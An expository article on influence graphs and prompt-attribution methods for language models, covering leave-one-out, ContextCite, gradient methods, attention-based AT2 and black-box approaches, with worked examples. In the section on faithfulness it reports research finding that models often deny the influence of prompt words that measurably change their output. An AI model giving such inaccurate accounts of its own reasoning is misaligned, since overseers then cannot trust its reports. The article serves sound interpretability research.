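# Influence graphs for attributing a language model's output to words and phrases in the prompt

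## What is an influence graph, and what question does it answer?

An influence graph is a directed graph that records which earlier pieces of text affected each later piece of a language model's output. Its nodes are words or phrases from the prompt and from the model's reply. Each edge points from an earlier piece to a later one, and its weight measures how much the earlier piece affected the later one. To find which parts of the prompt influenced an answer, one starts at the answer and follows the edges with large weights backwards to the prompt. Some routes are a single step, but the graph is needed for the longer ones, which pass through several lines of reasoning that the model wrote before the answer.

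An influence graph can help someone find the phrase in a prompt that keeps causing bad answers, or check which passage a claim in a machine-written summary came from. The need is more pressing for a company whose AI agent looks up records and promises refunds, because the source of a promise may be twenty messages back.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, point out that the software may cut even a word as ordinary as "spending" in two. Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer text. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*,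 write a single step as

$$x_t \sim P(x_t \mid \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{Y}_{<t}; \theta)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the prompt, $\mathcal{Y}_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training.

The term $\mathcal{Y}_{<t}$ makes it hard to attribute the output to the prompt. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the formula doesn't give the user's words priority over the model's own. Many models now write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer, and it can run to thousands of tokens. By the time such a model reaches its answer, much of its input may be text it wrote itself.

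Tokens are also hard for people to reason about, as Google's *Prompt Engineering with Sequence Salience* notes, and the prompt-debugging tool it describes can combine them into words, sentences or paragraphs. A span is any run of tokens that an analyst treats as one piece. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences, though its definitions allow anything from a word to a whole document. The choice of spans also affects what an analyst can learn. Miglani and colleagues observe that changing "Palm" in "Palm Coast, FL" while leaving "Coast" alone is unlikely to produce the name of any city in Florida. The model's reaction to an odd name may reveal little about the role of the real one.

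### Scoring a reply that already exists

Suppose somebody deletes a phrase from the prompt to see whether it mattered. If the model then writes a fresh reply, the new text may differ from the old in length, wording and order, and there is no longer one fixed thing to measure. Fixed-text scoring, which many papers call teacher forcing, gets round this by keeping the old reply. The analyst feeds the finished text through the model and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token already there, without letting it write anything new. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, define the score of a span as

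$$F(\mathcal{P}) = \sum_{i \in S} \ln \Pr(r_i \mid \mathcal{P}, r_{<i})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is again the prompt, $r_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the stored reply, $r_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before it, and $S$ lists the positions of the tokens to explain. The model scores each token given the prompt and the stored tokens before it. The effect of altering the prompt is the difference between the results of this calculation with the original and altered prompts.

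$F$ is the log-probability of the span, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is the sum of the log-probabilities of the span's tokens. If a span has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.4 and its log-probability is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8, or about −0.92 nats. A drop of about 0.69 nats means that the probability has halved, whether it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the average per token instead of the sum, which keeps a long reply from getting a large score merely because it is long. Both the sum and the average measure how likely the original reply has become, not what the model would now write.

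An attribution method takes a model, a text and a chosen output span, and returns a score for each earlier span. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one earlier span and measures the change in the output span's log-probability. Other methods use quantities inside the model. The scores from any of these methods become the weights on the graph's edges.

These scores measure what caused a statement, which is easily confused with what supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separate contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that led a model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that back the statement up. The two give different results when a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. A search for support finds nothing, because nothing in the prompt supports the false statement, while a search for causes should lead to the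 misread sentence. If the model ignored the prompt and relied on something it learned in training, contributive scores should be low everywhere. An influence graph is contributive, so a heavy edge means that one piece of text affected another, though the inference from one to the other may be bad.

### Why a heat map can miss the words that mattered

The usual way to display attribution scores is a heat map, which colours each word of the prompt by its score. This can be enough for short answers. Leap, an AI interpretability company, gave an example using PIZZA, its open-source attribution library. Leap told GPT-3.5 that Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils" and that John then enters the room. It asked what John thinks is in the box, and ended the prompt with an instruction to answer in 1 word. The model answered incorrectly. In the heat map, "1" and "word" scored 0.27 and 0.31,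 while each fragment of "pencils" scored 0.09. Leap changed the instruction and the answer improved.

Things get harder once the model reasons in writing. Take an invented word problem whose prompt has three phrases, with a reply of three lines:

| Span | Text | Origin | Earlier spans it should need |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Tom has 3 boxes | prompt | – |
| P2 | each holds 4 apples | prompt | – |
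| P3 | he gives away 2 | prompt | – |
| G1 | 3 × 4 = 12 | model | P1, P2 |
| G2 | 12 − 2 = 10 | model | G1, P3 |
| G3 | The answer is 10 | model | G2 |

G3 depends on all three phrases of the prompt, but a heat map that uses leave-one-out to link G3 directly to the prompt could be almost blank. If we delete P1 and keep everything else, including the lines the model wrote, "12 − 2 = 10" still comes immediately before G3. "The answer is 10" should therefore remain about as probable as before, so P1 gets a score near zero. P2 also gets a score near zero when it is deleted instead. P3 may score low too, since its 2 already appears in G2.

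The method correctly measured direct influence, which is the effect of a span on a later span while everything written in between stays fixed. The direct influence of P1 on G3 is small. But direct influence doesn't answer someone who asks why the answer is 10, because they want to know about the boxes.

To build a graph, the analyst asks the same question about every line of the reply. Without P1, the first 3 in "3 × 4 = 12" has no source, so G1 should become much less probable and the edge from P1 to G1 should be heavy. The same applies to the edge from P2 to G1. G1 and P3 feed G2, and G2 feeds G3. Of the twelve edges that these six spans allow, five should carry most of the weight, and tracing them back from G3 through G2 and G1 leads to the boxes and the apples. A span's propagated influence is the sum of its influence over all such paths, both direct and through intermediate text. *Tracing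 the Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that handle images as well as text, where a source token can contribute to a later one directly or through tokens that the model generated in between.

The graph is likely to recover P1 and P2 here, but it may not. If the attribution method gets the edge from G1 to G2 wrong, tracing back from G2 will miss everything that leads to G1, even if the other edges are accurate.

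Walker and Ewetz show the same pattern with a real model. They took school-level maths questions and inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences, so that only the odd-numbered sentences carried information. In one of their examples, direct attribution of the final answer missed the first and third sentences, though the calculation needed both. Their graph, with edge weights from the same underlying attribution method, identified every relevant sentence and none of the fillers. This is a single example that they chose to display, so it doesn't show how common the failure is.

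In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an established method for attributing single tokens on Qwen-3 8B. The model had to find several key items scattered through a long text, and they used only questions it answered correctly both with and without written reasoning. With extended reasoning, the share of the total score that went to the model's own reasoning rose from roughly 80% to over 90%, and the share of the truly important prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%. The ranking excluded the model's own tokens, so the fall means that the method also ranked the prompt's tokens less accurately. The experiment covers one model, one kind of task and one attribution method, and the method missed most of the important tokens even without extended reasoning.

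The problem with tracing only one step back is easier to see in conversations. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline's support agent that told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. One-step attribution gave its highest score to the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. The promise came from an earlier decision about eligibility, which was based on the customer's stated health reason and an insurance field in a record the agent had looked up. An overseer could neither support nor refute the promise from the confirmation alone.

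Walker and Ewetz define the graph as $\mathcal{G} = (V, E, w)$, where $V$ is the set of tokens in the prompt and the reply, $E$ is the set of edges, and $w$ gives their weights. Every edge runs from an earlier token to a later one that the model wrote, so no edge ends in the prompt and the graph has no cycles. The same definition works with sentences or longer spans as nodes.

### Three questions that share a vocabulary

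The question "Why did the model write that the answer is 10?" has at least three good answers: the prompt mentioned 3 boxes, the model saw many similar word problems in training, and some part of the network carried out a subtraction. All three can be true at once, and a separate line of research pursues each. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these feature, data and component attribution, respectively. They argue that the three use the same few techniques and differ mainly in what receives a score. The shared techniques have led to overlapping names, which can easily mislead a newcomer.

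Influence graphs are a form of feature attribution, in which the analyst keeps the model fixed and varies the text. Influence functions, despite the similar name, belong to data attribution, which identifies the training documents that shaped the model's behaviour. Data attribution also has a leave-one-out method, but it requires removing a document and retraining the whole model, which is infeasible for a large model with millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result without retraining, using the gradients of the model's error and the matrix of its second derivatives. It might identify a page of arithmetic exercises that made the model better at problems like Tom's, but it can't show whether "3 boxes" mattered to this particular answer.

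Component attribution looks inside the network. Its best-known form for language models is circuit tracing, which follows a computation through features, internal patterns of activity that researchers can often describe in words. The term "attribution graph" usually refers to the graph that circuit tracing produces. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), for instance, the nodes are features inside the small model Gemma-2-2B, and a second language model describes each feature from snippets of text that activate it. Walker and Ewetz use the same term for an influence graph, whose nodes are pieces of text. They present it as an abstraction for tracing influence through a reply and don't claim to interpret the model's internal computation. An edge from P1 to G1 shows that the number of boxes affected the multiplication, but not how the network multiplied, which circuit tracing would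 investigate.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Asking a model "why did you respond that way?" is easier than building an influence graph, but Leap objects that the reply is new text conditioned on a new question, and nothing guarantees that it reports the cause of the earlier response. Jiang and colleagues tested this and found that models frequently deny the influence of words whose removal measurably changes their output.

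An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drove the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. For Tom's apples, an explanation that names P1, P2 and P3 is very plausible, because a person would use those phrases to solve the puzzle. But if the model had seen this puzzle in training and would have written 10 even with the boxes deleted from the prompt and no working on the page, that explanation would be false, and a faithful one would look strange. Because readers can't tell these cases apart by how convincing an explanation is, researchers check faithfulness by intervention. They most often use a deletion test, which removes spans in order of their scores and tracks how fast the output's probability falls.

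## How is the influence of one word on one output measured?

With leave-one-out, the edge from an earlier span $s$ to an output span $t$ has the weight

$$w(s \to t) = \ln \Pr(t \mid c) - \ln \Pr(t \mid c \setminus s)$$

where $c$ is everything that comes before $t$, and $c \setminus s$ is the same text without $s$. Fixed-text scoring supplies both terms.

In the word problem about Tom's apples, suppose the model gives the line G1, "3 × 4 = 12", a probability of 0.60 with the whole prompt and 0.134 without P1, "Tom has 3 boxes". The natural logarithms are −0.51 and −2.01, so the edge from P1 to G1 has a weight of 1.5 nats, which means the phrase made the line about four and a half times as likely. A weight is negative when the phrase makes the line less likely. If deleting P3, "he gives away 2", raised the probability of G1 from 0.60 to 0.66, the edge from P3 to G1 would have a weight of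 about −0.1 nats.

Negative weights sometimes appear in unexpected places. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled film reviews as examples and asked it to label a fifth, which was favourable. They scored the examples with Shapley values, which average each example's effect over many combinations of the others. All four examples lowered the probability of the answer "Positive", and a glowing review labelled "Positive" lowered it most.

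Leave-one-out takes one forward pass (one run of the model over the text) for the intact text and one for each span removed. Each pass scores every token in the reply, so deleting P1 once gives the weights of its edges to G1, G2 and G3, and six passes cover all twelve edges in Tom's graph. But a prompt of several thousand words, with each word as its own span, takes several thousand passes. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests some shortcuts. A smaller model can replace the large one, the analyst can score large chunks first and then the spans within the important ones, or the smaller model can discard unpromising spans before the large one scores the rest. These shortcuts are faster but less accurate, and smaller replacement models gave attributions that were less faithful to the large model's.

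### What to put in the gap

There are several ways to remove a phrase, and they produce different weights. In ContextCite, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens, though they note that they could have used a placeholder instead. Without P1, Tom's problem begins "each holds 4 apples", and some of the drop in G1 may come from the broken grammar instead of the missing number. A neutral replacement such as "Tom has some boxes" keeps the sentence intact and removes only the number. A plausible replacement such as "Tom has 5 boxes" would probably cause the largest drop, because it makes the model more likely to write "5 × 4". Each method compares "3 boxes" with a different alternative, so none of the three results is the phrase's true influence.

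Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the sentence, to avoid unnatural inputs such as one where only half of "Palm Coast" has changed. In their example about a lawyer in Florida, "Dave" becomes "Sarah" and "Palm Coast" becomes "Seattle". A city and its state can change together, which avoids putting Seattle in Florida. Because the score depends on the replacement, their software can also draw replacements from a list, such as common first names, and measure the effect of "Dave" against all of them.

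Writing replacements by hand is slow, so *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) generates them with RoBERTa, a language model that fills in blanks. The method explains one output token at a time. It starts by giving the preceding tokens random importance scores. It then replaces a random 30% of those tokens with RoBERTa's predictions and measures how much the output token's probability falls. The bigger the fall, the more the replaced tokens' scores rise and the other tokens' scores drop. The method repeats the replacement and scoring until the original output token is still among the model's three most likely when RoBERTa replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

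On six models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the loop took between 108 and 364 steps on average with RoBERTa's words, and between 3,126 and 4,878 with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. But RoBERTa's plausible words didn't make the explanations better. Random words scored higher in ten of the twelve comparisons on the paper's two measures of faithfulness.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement at all. They compare the probability of the reply $r$ given the real prompt $p$ with its average probability over every token that could have stood in the same place:

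$$A = \ln \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v \Pr(r \mid p_v)\,\Pr(v \mid \text{rest of the prompt})}$$

Here $p_v$ is the prompt with token $v$ in the position under study. The last factor measures how well $v$ fits the words on both sides, and is derived from the model's own next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule. In "Tom has 3 boxes", replacing "3" with "5" therefore gets a large weight, and replacing it with "because" gets almost none. The exact sum takes a lot of computation because, for each position in the prompt, it has one term for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands.

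### Which change to measure

Leave-one-out follows only the probability of the words that the model wrote. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, point out that many other continuations may be plausible. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two complete distributions over the vocabulary:

$$D(q \,\|\, q') = \sum_w q(w) \ln \frac{q(w)}{q'(w)}$$

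where $q$ is the model's prediction with the full context and $q'$ is its prediction with less. The divergence is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise.

The choice of measure can change the result. Suppose the next token is "12" with probability 0.50, "7" with probability 0.45 and "9" with probability 0.05, and that removing a phrase swaps the probabilities of "7" and "9". Leave-one-out gives the phrase a weight of zero because the probability of "12" is unchanged, but the divergence between the two distributions is 0.88 nats. For an influence graph, zero is usually the better weight, because the edge is meant to explain why the model wrote "12". The divergence is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether removing a phrase made "12" more or less likely. Cífka and Liutkus themselves suggest that a measure tied to the generated token may suit model-generated text.

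Their method starts with only the token just before the target and extends the context to the left, one token at a time. Each new token's score is how much closer it brings the prediction to the full-context one. In a passage about an owl that flies through a dining room, where the target was "birds" in "mortally afraid of birds", the earlier words "owl" and "swoop" stood out. A high score means that a token adds something the words after it didn't already supply, not that it matters by itself. If a prompt states the same fact twice, the later statement therefore tends to get the higher score. A score is negative when a token moves the prediction further from the full-context one. A document of $N$ tokens needs $N$ runs, which together cover every target token.

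Feng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, measure influence on a narrower target, the model's choice between two words. They ask why the model writes "guys" and not "guy" after "Tracy praises those lucky", and score each word in the prompt by how much the probability of "guys" rises relative to "guy" when the model reaches that word. A word that raises both probabilities equally scores zero. This helps an analyst explain one feature of the output, such as its grammar, rather than the topic of the sentence.

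### Fitting a formula to many removals

Leave-one-out tests one span per pass. ContextCite removes about half of the spans in each pass and works out afterwards which ones mattered. The analyst draws a random list of ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a source and 0 deletes it. In Tom's problem, the list (1, 0, 1) keeps P1 and P3 and deletes P2. The model scores the stored output span with whatever is left. After 32 to 256 such trials, the analyst fits a linear formula to the results:

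$$\ln \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here $v$ is the list of ones and zeros, $p(v)$ is the probability of the output span under that list, and $b$ is a constant. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the output span. Log-odds suit a linear formula because both can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Using log-odds puts ContextCite's weights on a different scale from leave-one-out's. For example, the fall in G1's probability from 0.60 to 0.134 is a drop of 1.5 nats in log-probability but 2.27 in log-odds. The two scales are nearly the same for improbable spans, which include most long ones.

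In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 trials for a context of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This is reasonable only if few sentences matter. To check this, the researchers counted the sentences whose removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. The number was often small, even in long contexts. In the 98-sentence example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences accounted for most of the effect. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as a linear formula assumes. This assumption fails when words matter only in combination.

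"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" compares its method, ContextCite, with leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and a measure of text similarity. The tests used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering news summaries and question answering. With 32 trials, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the others. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal most lowers the output's probability, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly. But the tests also removed the top three and top five sentences together, and checked how well each method predicted the effect of random removals.

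The two methods also measure slightly different effects. Leave-one-out removes a sentence from an otherwise complete text, while a ContextCite coefficient reflects what the sentence contributes when about half of the others are missing. Leave-one-out therefore comes closer to measuring what one phrase did in this prompt. ContextCite needs far fewer passes through the model when the prompt has many sentences, but for Tom's three phrases it would use more passes than necessary.

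### Following the slope

Someone with the model's weights can estimate influence without removing anything from the prompt. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. A backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient, which is how fast the output span's log-probability changes as each number changes. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradient for every token in the prompt.

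An embedding often has thousands of numbers, each with its own slope, but an edge has only one weight. Some methods add up the absolute values of the slopes. This measures how sensitive the output is to a token, but not whether the token made the output more or less likely. Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds the products. The sum estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero, assuming the slopes stay constant.

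The slope often does change. Take a toy model with one input, whose output rises in step with the input up to 1 and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the slope there is zero, so gradient times input gives it no credit. Yet setting the input to 0 would bring the output down from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline $b$, often a vector of zeros, to the real input $x$:

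$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(x - b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy model, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. More generally, the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. Software approximates the integral by sampling points along the path, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass. Different baselines give different scores, which is the same problem that arose with replacement words. The intermediate points are also strange inputs, because nothing in the vocabulary lies halfway between zero and "boxes".

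Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that slopes can miss influence and that attribution should include curvature. At the top of a hill the slope is zero, but a step in any direction leads down. The second derivatives, which together form a matrix called the Hessian, detect this. HETA scores the influence of token $i$ on the target token $T$ as

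$$\text{Attr}(i \to T) = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$S_i$ measures curvature. The full Hessian is too large to store, so HETA estimates the part it needs by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors. $I_i$ is the divergence between the model's predictions before and after masking token $i$. $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that flows through the layers to the target, adjusted for the size of the vectors the attention carries. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 0.5 in the experiments. Every part of the formula is zero or positive, so HETA can't show that a token made the output less likely.

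Curvature can reveal influence at a peak, where the slope is zero but the function bends, but not where the function is nearly flat. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of $\ln(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$, where the slope is almost zero although a large enough step still changes the output. But the second derivative is almost zero there too. At $z = -10$, both are about 0.000045. Only a finite change reveals the effect, and HETA makes one through $I_i$, which is a form of removal.

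Pramanik and colleagues report large gains in faithfulness. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on one measure in a test of long-range word associations, and the best rival method scored 2.05. The rivals' figures need checking before anyone relies on that gap. Five rows of the GPT-J comparison match, to within rounding, five rows in Zhao and Shan's table of results averaged over six models, and four of the five are labeled with a different method. For example, the figures for ContextCite match Zhao and Shan's figures for gradient times input.

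Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA also takes more time and memory and is inefficient on long texts. Their default version approximates the Hessian within windows of 512 tokens, and for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters they calculate curvature in only the last six layers. An influence graph over a long chain of thought may need scores for hundreds of output spans, so researchers studying long reasoning have favoured methods that need only one or two passes.

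### Reading attention weights

A language model already computes numbers that look like edge weights. At each position in the text, a component called an attention head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and mixes information from those tokens in proportion. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 448 sets of weights for every token it generates. Averaging them gives a heat map with almost no extra computation.

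In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether a map of attention weights explains anything. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) summarise part of the dispute in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed poorly with gradients, and that large changes to the weights often had little effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights helped predict the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted it better. On the other side, according to Shilpika and colleagues, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation.

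Raw attention weights can be misleading. A large weight on a token has little effect if the vector it brings in is small. After the first layer, the vector at one token's position already contains information from earlier tokens, so attention to "boxes" may reflect information from the "3". And because the weights must add up to one, some tokens will receive attention even when nothing in the prompt matters. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested averaged attention on text generation, it came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, and an analyst with a new model couldn't have known in advance which result to expect.

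Attribution with Attention, or AT2, is the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry propose. It keeps the weights but learns which heads to rely on. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for a kicker's shortest field goal. The reply mentioned distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head gave high weights to those three numbers in the report, while two others concentrated on words that seemed unrelated. An average treats the three heads alike. AT2 gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ its own coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$:

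$$\text{score}(s \to t) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s, t)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s, t)$ is the attention that the head gives to span $s$ while the model writes span $t$, summed over the tokens of $s$ and averaged over those of $t$. To find the coefficients, they ran 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, and chose the values whose scores best matched the measured effects.

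Training therefore takes about 64,000 forward passes, and each model needs its own coefficients. Once trained, AT2 computes an attribution in less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for each output span, so AT2 takes less total compute after roughly 2,000 attributions, which isn't many when every line of a long reply needs one. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, AT2 did about as well as regression with many removals and consistently beat averaged attention and gradients. Coefficients learned from general training data worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

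These results give a more practical answer to the 2019 dispute. Attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of removing parts of the prompt, but it took actual removals to learn which heads carry that information. AT2's scores are still predictions, so it may be worth checking important edges directly with leave-one-out.

AT2's training procedure rewards correlation within each example. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged. AT2 should therefore be good at ranking the spans that feed G1. But this complicates building a graph, because a score of 0.4 on an edge into G1 needn't represent the same influence as 0.4 on an edge into G2, and neither score is in nats.

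### When the model returns only text

Many people can reach a model only through an API, an interface that lets other software send prompts and receive replies. If the API reports probabilities for text the user supplies, leave-one-out and ContextCite still work. If it returns only text, fixed-text scoring is impossible. Comparing one reply from before a change to the prompt with one from after it gives only weak evidence of the change's effect, because a model often gives different replies to the same prompt.

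Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, compare groups of replies instead. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis or DBSA, swaps a word for one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and collects many replies to each version of the prompt. It then turns every reply into a vector that represents its meaning, so that two wordings of the same medical advice count as nearly identical. The difference between the groups $Y$ and $Y'$ is the energy distance:

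$$E = 2\,d(Y, Y') - d(Y, Y) - d(Y', Y')$$

where $d$ is the average distance between a reply from one group and a reply from the other. If the swap had no effect, replies from different groups should differ about as much as replies from the same group, and $E$ should be close to zero. A statistical test estimates how easily chance could have produced the difference. In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the replies were sensitive to the person's name, which shouldn't have mattered.

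DBSA needs 10,000 replies for a 100-word prompt if each word has five neighbours and each altered prompt gets 20 replies. It also measures something different from an edge in an influence graph. It can show that "3 boxes" affects what the model tends to say about Tom, but it can't give a weight to the edge from P1 to G1, because the line G1 may not appear in the new replies.

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, apply regression to this problem. They make many small edits to the prompt, measure how much each one changes the output's meaning, and fit a linear formula, giving more weight to edited prompts that are closer to the original. They tested the method on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. The formula's coefficients show which words affect the output, but not whether a word made the original reply more likely.

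An alternative is to train a substitute for the model and query that instead. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, start with a collection of prompts and the model's replies. They train an energy-based model, which assigns a number, the energy, to a prompt and a reply. It is trained to give real pairs low energy and mismatched pairs high energy. A smaller network, the interpreter, then learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have low energy with a given reply sentence and the rest have high energy. A penalty keeps the selection short. After training, the interpreter needs no further calls to the original model's API.

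Rezaee and colleagues call this observational attribution, not causal modelling. This seriously limits its use in an influence graph because the energy-based model mainly learns which sentences tend to go together. If the target model ignored a relevant sentence in the prompt and answered from what it had learned in training, the sentence and the answer would still go together, and the interpreter would probably link them. Training can optionally include new replies to prompts with some sentences masked, which adds a little evidence from intervention. An edge from this method is a reason to suspect influence, and someone with access to probabilities should test it by removing the sentence.

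The table compares what the main methods need. A signed score separates spans that made the output more likely from spans that made it less likely.

| Method | Access needed | Forward passes | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Log-probabilities | One per source span, plus one | Yes |
| ReAGent | Next-token probabilities | About 100 to 360 steps per run, for each output token | No |
| Context length probing | Full next-token distribution | One per token of the document | Yes, relative to the full-context prediction |
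| ContextCite | Log-probabilities | 32 to 256 per output span | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Model weights | One, plus one backward pass | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Model weights | One per point on the path, each with a backward pass | Yes |
| HETA | Model weights | One masked pass per token, plus the curvature estimates | No |
| Averaged attention | Attention weights | One, or none if the weights were saved | No |
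| AT2 | Attention weights | About 64,000 once, then the cost of less than one | Yes, but without a fixed scale |
| DBSA | Text only | Many full replies for each word | No |
| Energy-based surrogate | Text only | None after training | No, it selects sentences or leaves them out |

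## What if words matter only together?

All of these methods score each span in a list separately, which can go wrong in two ways. A span may be too small to mean anything on its own, like "Palm" without "Coast". Or two spans may have the same effect, so removing only one changes nothing and both look unimportant.

### From tokens to phrases

The simplest way to get sensible spans is to mark them by hand. A tutorial for Captum, the software library described by Miglani and colleagues, uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into 18 tokens. The user can replace the tokens with a template that has five blanks, for name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Grouping the city with the state and the name with the pronoun leaves three nodes, for the person, the place and the job.

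A template also limits which influences the graph can show. The words "lives in" are fixed text here, so they never get a score. Yet when the tutorial scored every token with integrated gradients, "lives" came out as the most important. The template scores came from other methods, so the choice of nodes may not explain the whole difference.

Sequence Salience, the tool from Google, first scores each token, then sums the token scores within each sentence or paragraph. If scores can't be negative, this favours long spans. Thirty tokens at 0.02 each add up to 0.6, while two tokens at 0.2 each add up to only 0.4. If scores can be negative, a sentence whose tokens have strong effects in both directions may score zero.

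In Google's example, a prompt asks for restaurant recommendations and includes three worked examples. The model suggested quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. Among individual sentences, the opening instruction scored highest, followed by the "Analysis" lines of the worked examples. The highest-scoring of those lines, about onion soup, was correct, but the next line mistakenly recommended the soup to someone who dislikes onions. Correcting that recommendation fixed the model's answer. The sentence-level map had therefore highlighted the line before the error. A map with whole examples as nodes would have included the error, but the user would still have had to find it within the example.

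Marking phrases by hand is impractical in a long document. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which automates this and, like one of the shortcuts in AttriBoT, works from coarse spans to fine ones. It uses a parser, software that works out the grammar of a sentence, to cut each sentence into phrases below a maximum length, then rejoins some of the very short ones. MExGen scores the large units first and rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It splits only the units that score above a threshold and rank among the top few, then scores the pieces. For a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 1,000 removals, while scoring the sentences and then the words in the top three takes 115.

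Monteiro Paes and colleagues used deletion tests on news summaries and question answering, removing up to 20% of the tokens, to compare MExGen with PartitionSHAP, which divides the text into spans without using grammar. MExGen did better in seven of eight model-dataset pairs. Its largest lead was for Llama 3 8B answering questions about short passages, where the version of MExGen that fits a linear formula scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. In the eighth pair, PartitionSHAP scored 33.2 and MExGen 32.1. Using grammatical phrases may not explain all of MExGen's advantage. In one test, the researchers gave an older linear method the same units and the same number of queries, and MExGen still did better, so some of the gain came from how it scores the units.

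They also asked two models to rank the units. MExGen's linear version was more faithful than the models' own rankings in every comparison, though only by 14.1 to 13.5 for DeepSeek-V3 on one of the news datasets.

Working from coarse to fine can miss repeated information if the first stage uses leave-one-out. When two paragraphs state the same fact, removing either one leaves the other in place. Both may then score too low for MExGen to split them, in which case the phrases inside never get a score.

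### Searching for a combination

The same thing happens with single words. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is removed, a model can guess it from the other. Leave-one-out therefore gives both words low scores, and according to Chang and colleagues the highest score would go to "his".

Their method, Joint Prompt Attribution or JoPA, looks for the set of words that matters most when all of them are missing. The user chooses a number $k$, and JoPA searches for the set $S$ of $k$ tokens that maximises

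$$\Pr(r \mid p) - \Pr(r \mid p \setminus S)$$

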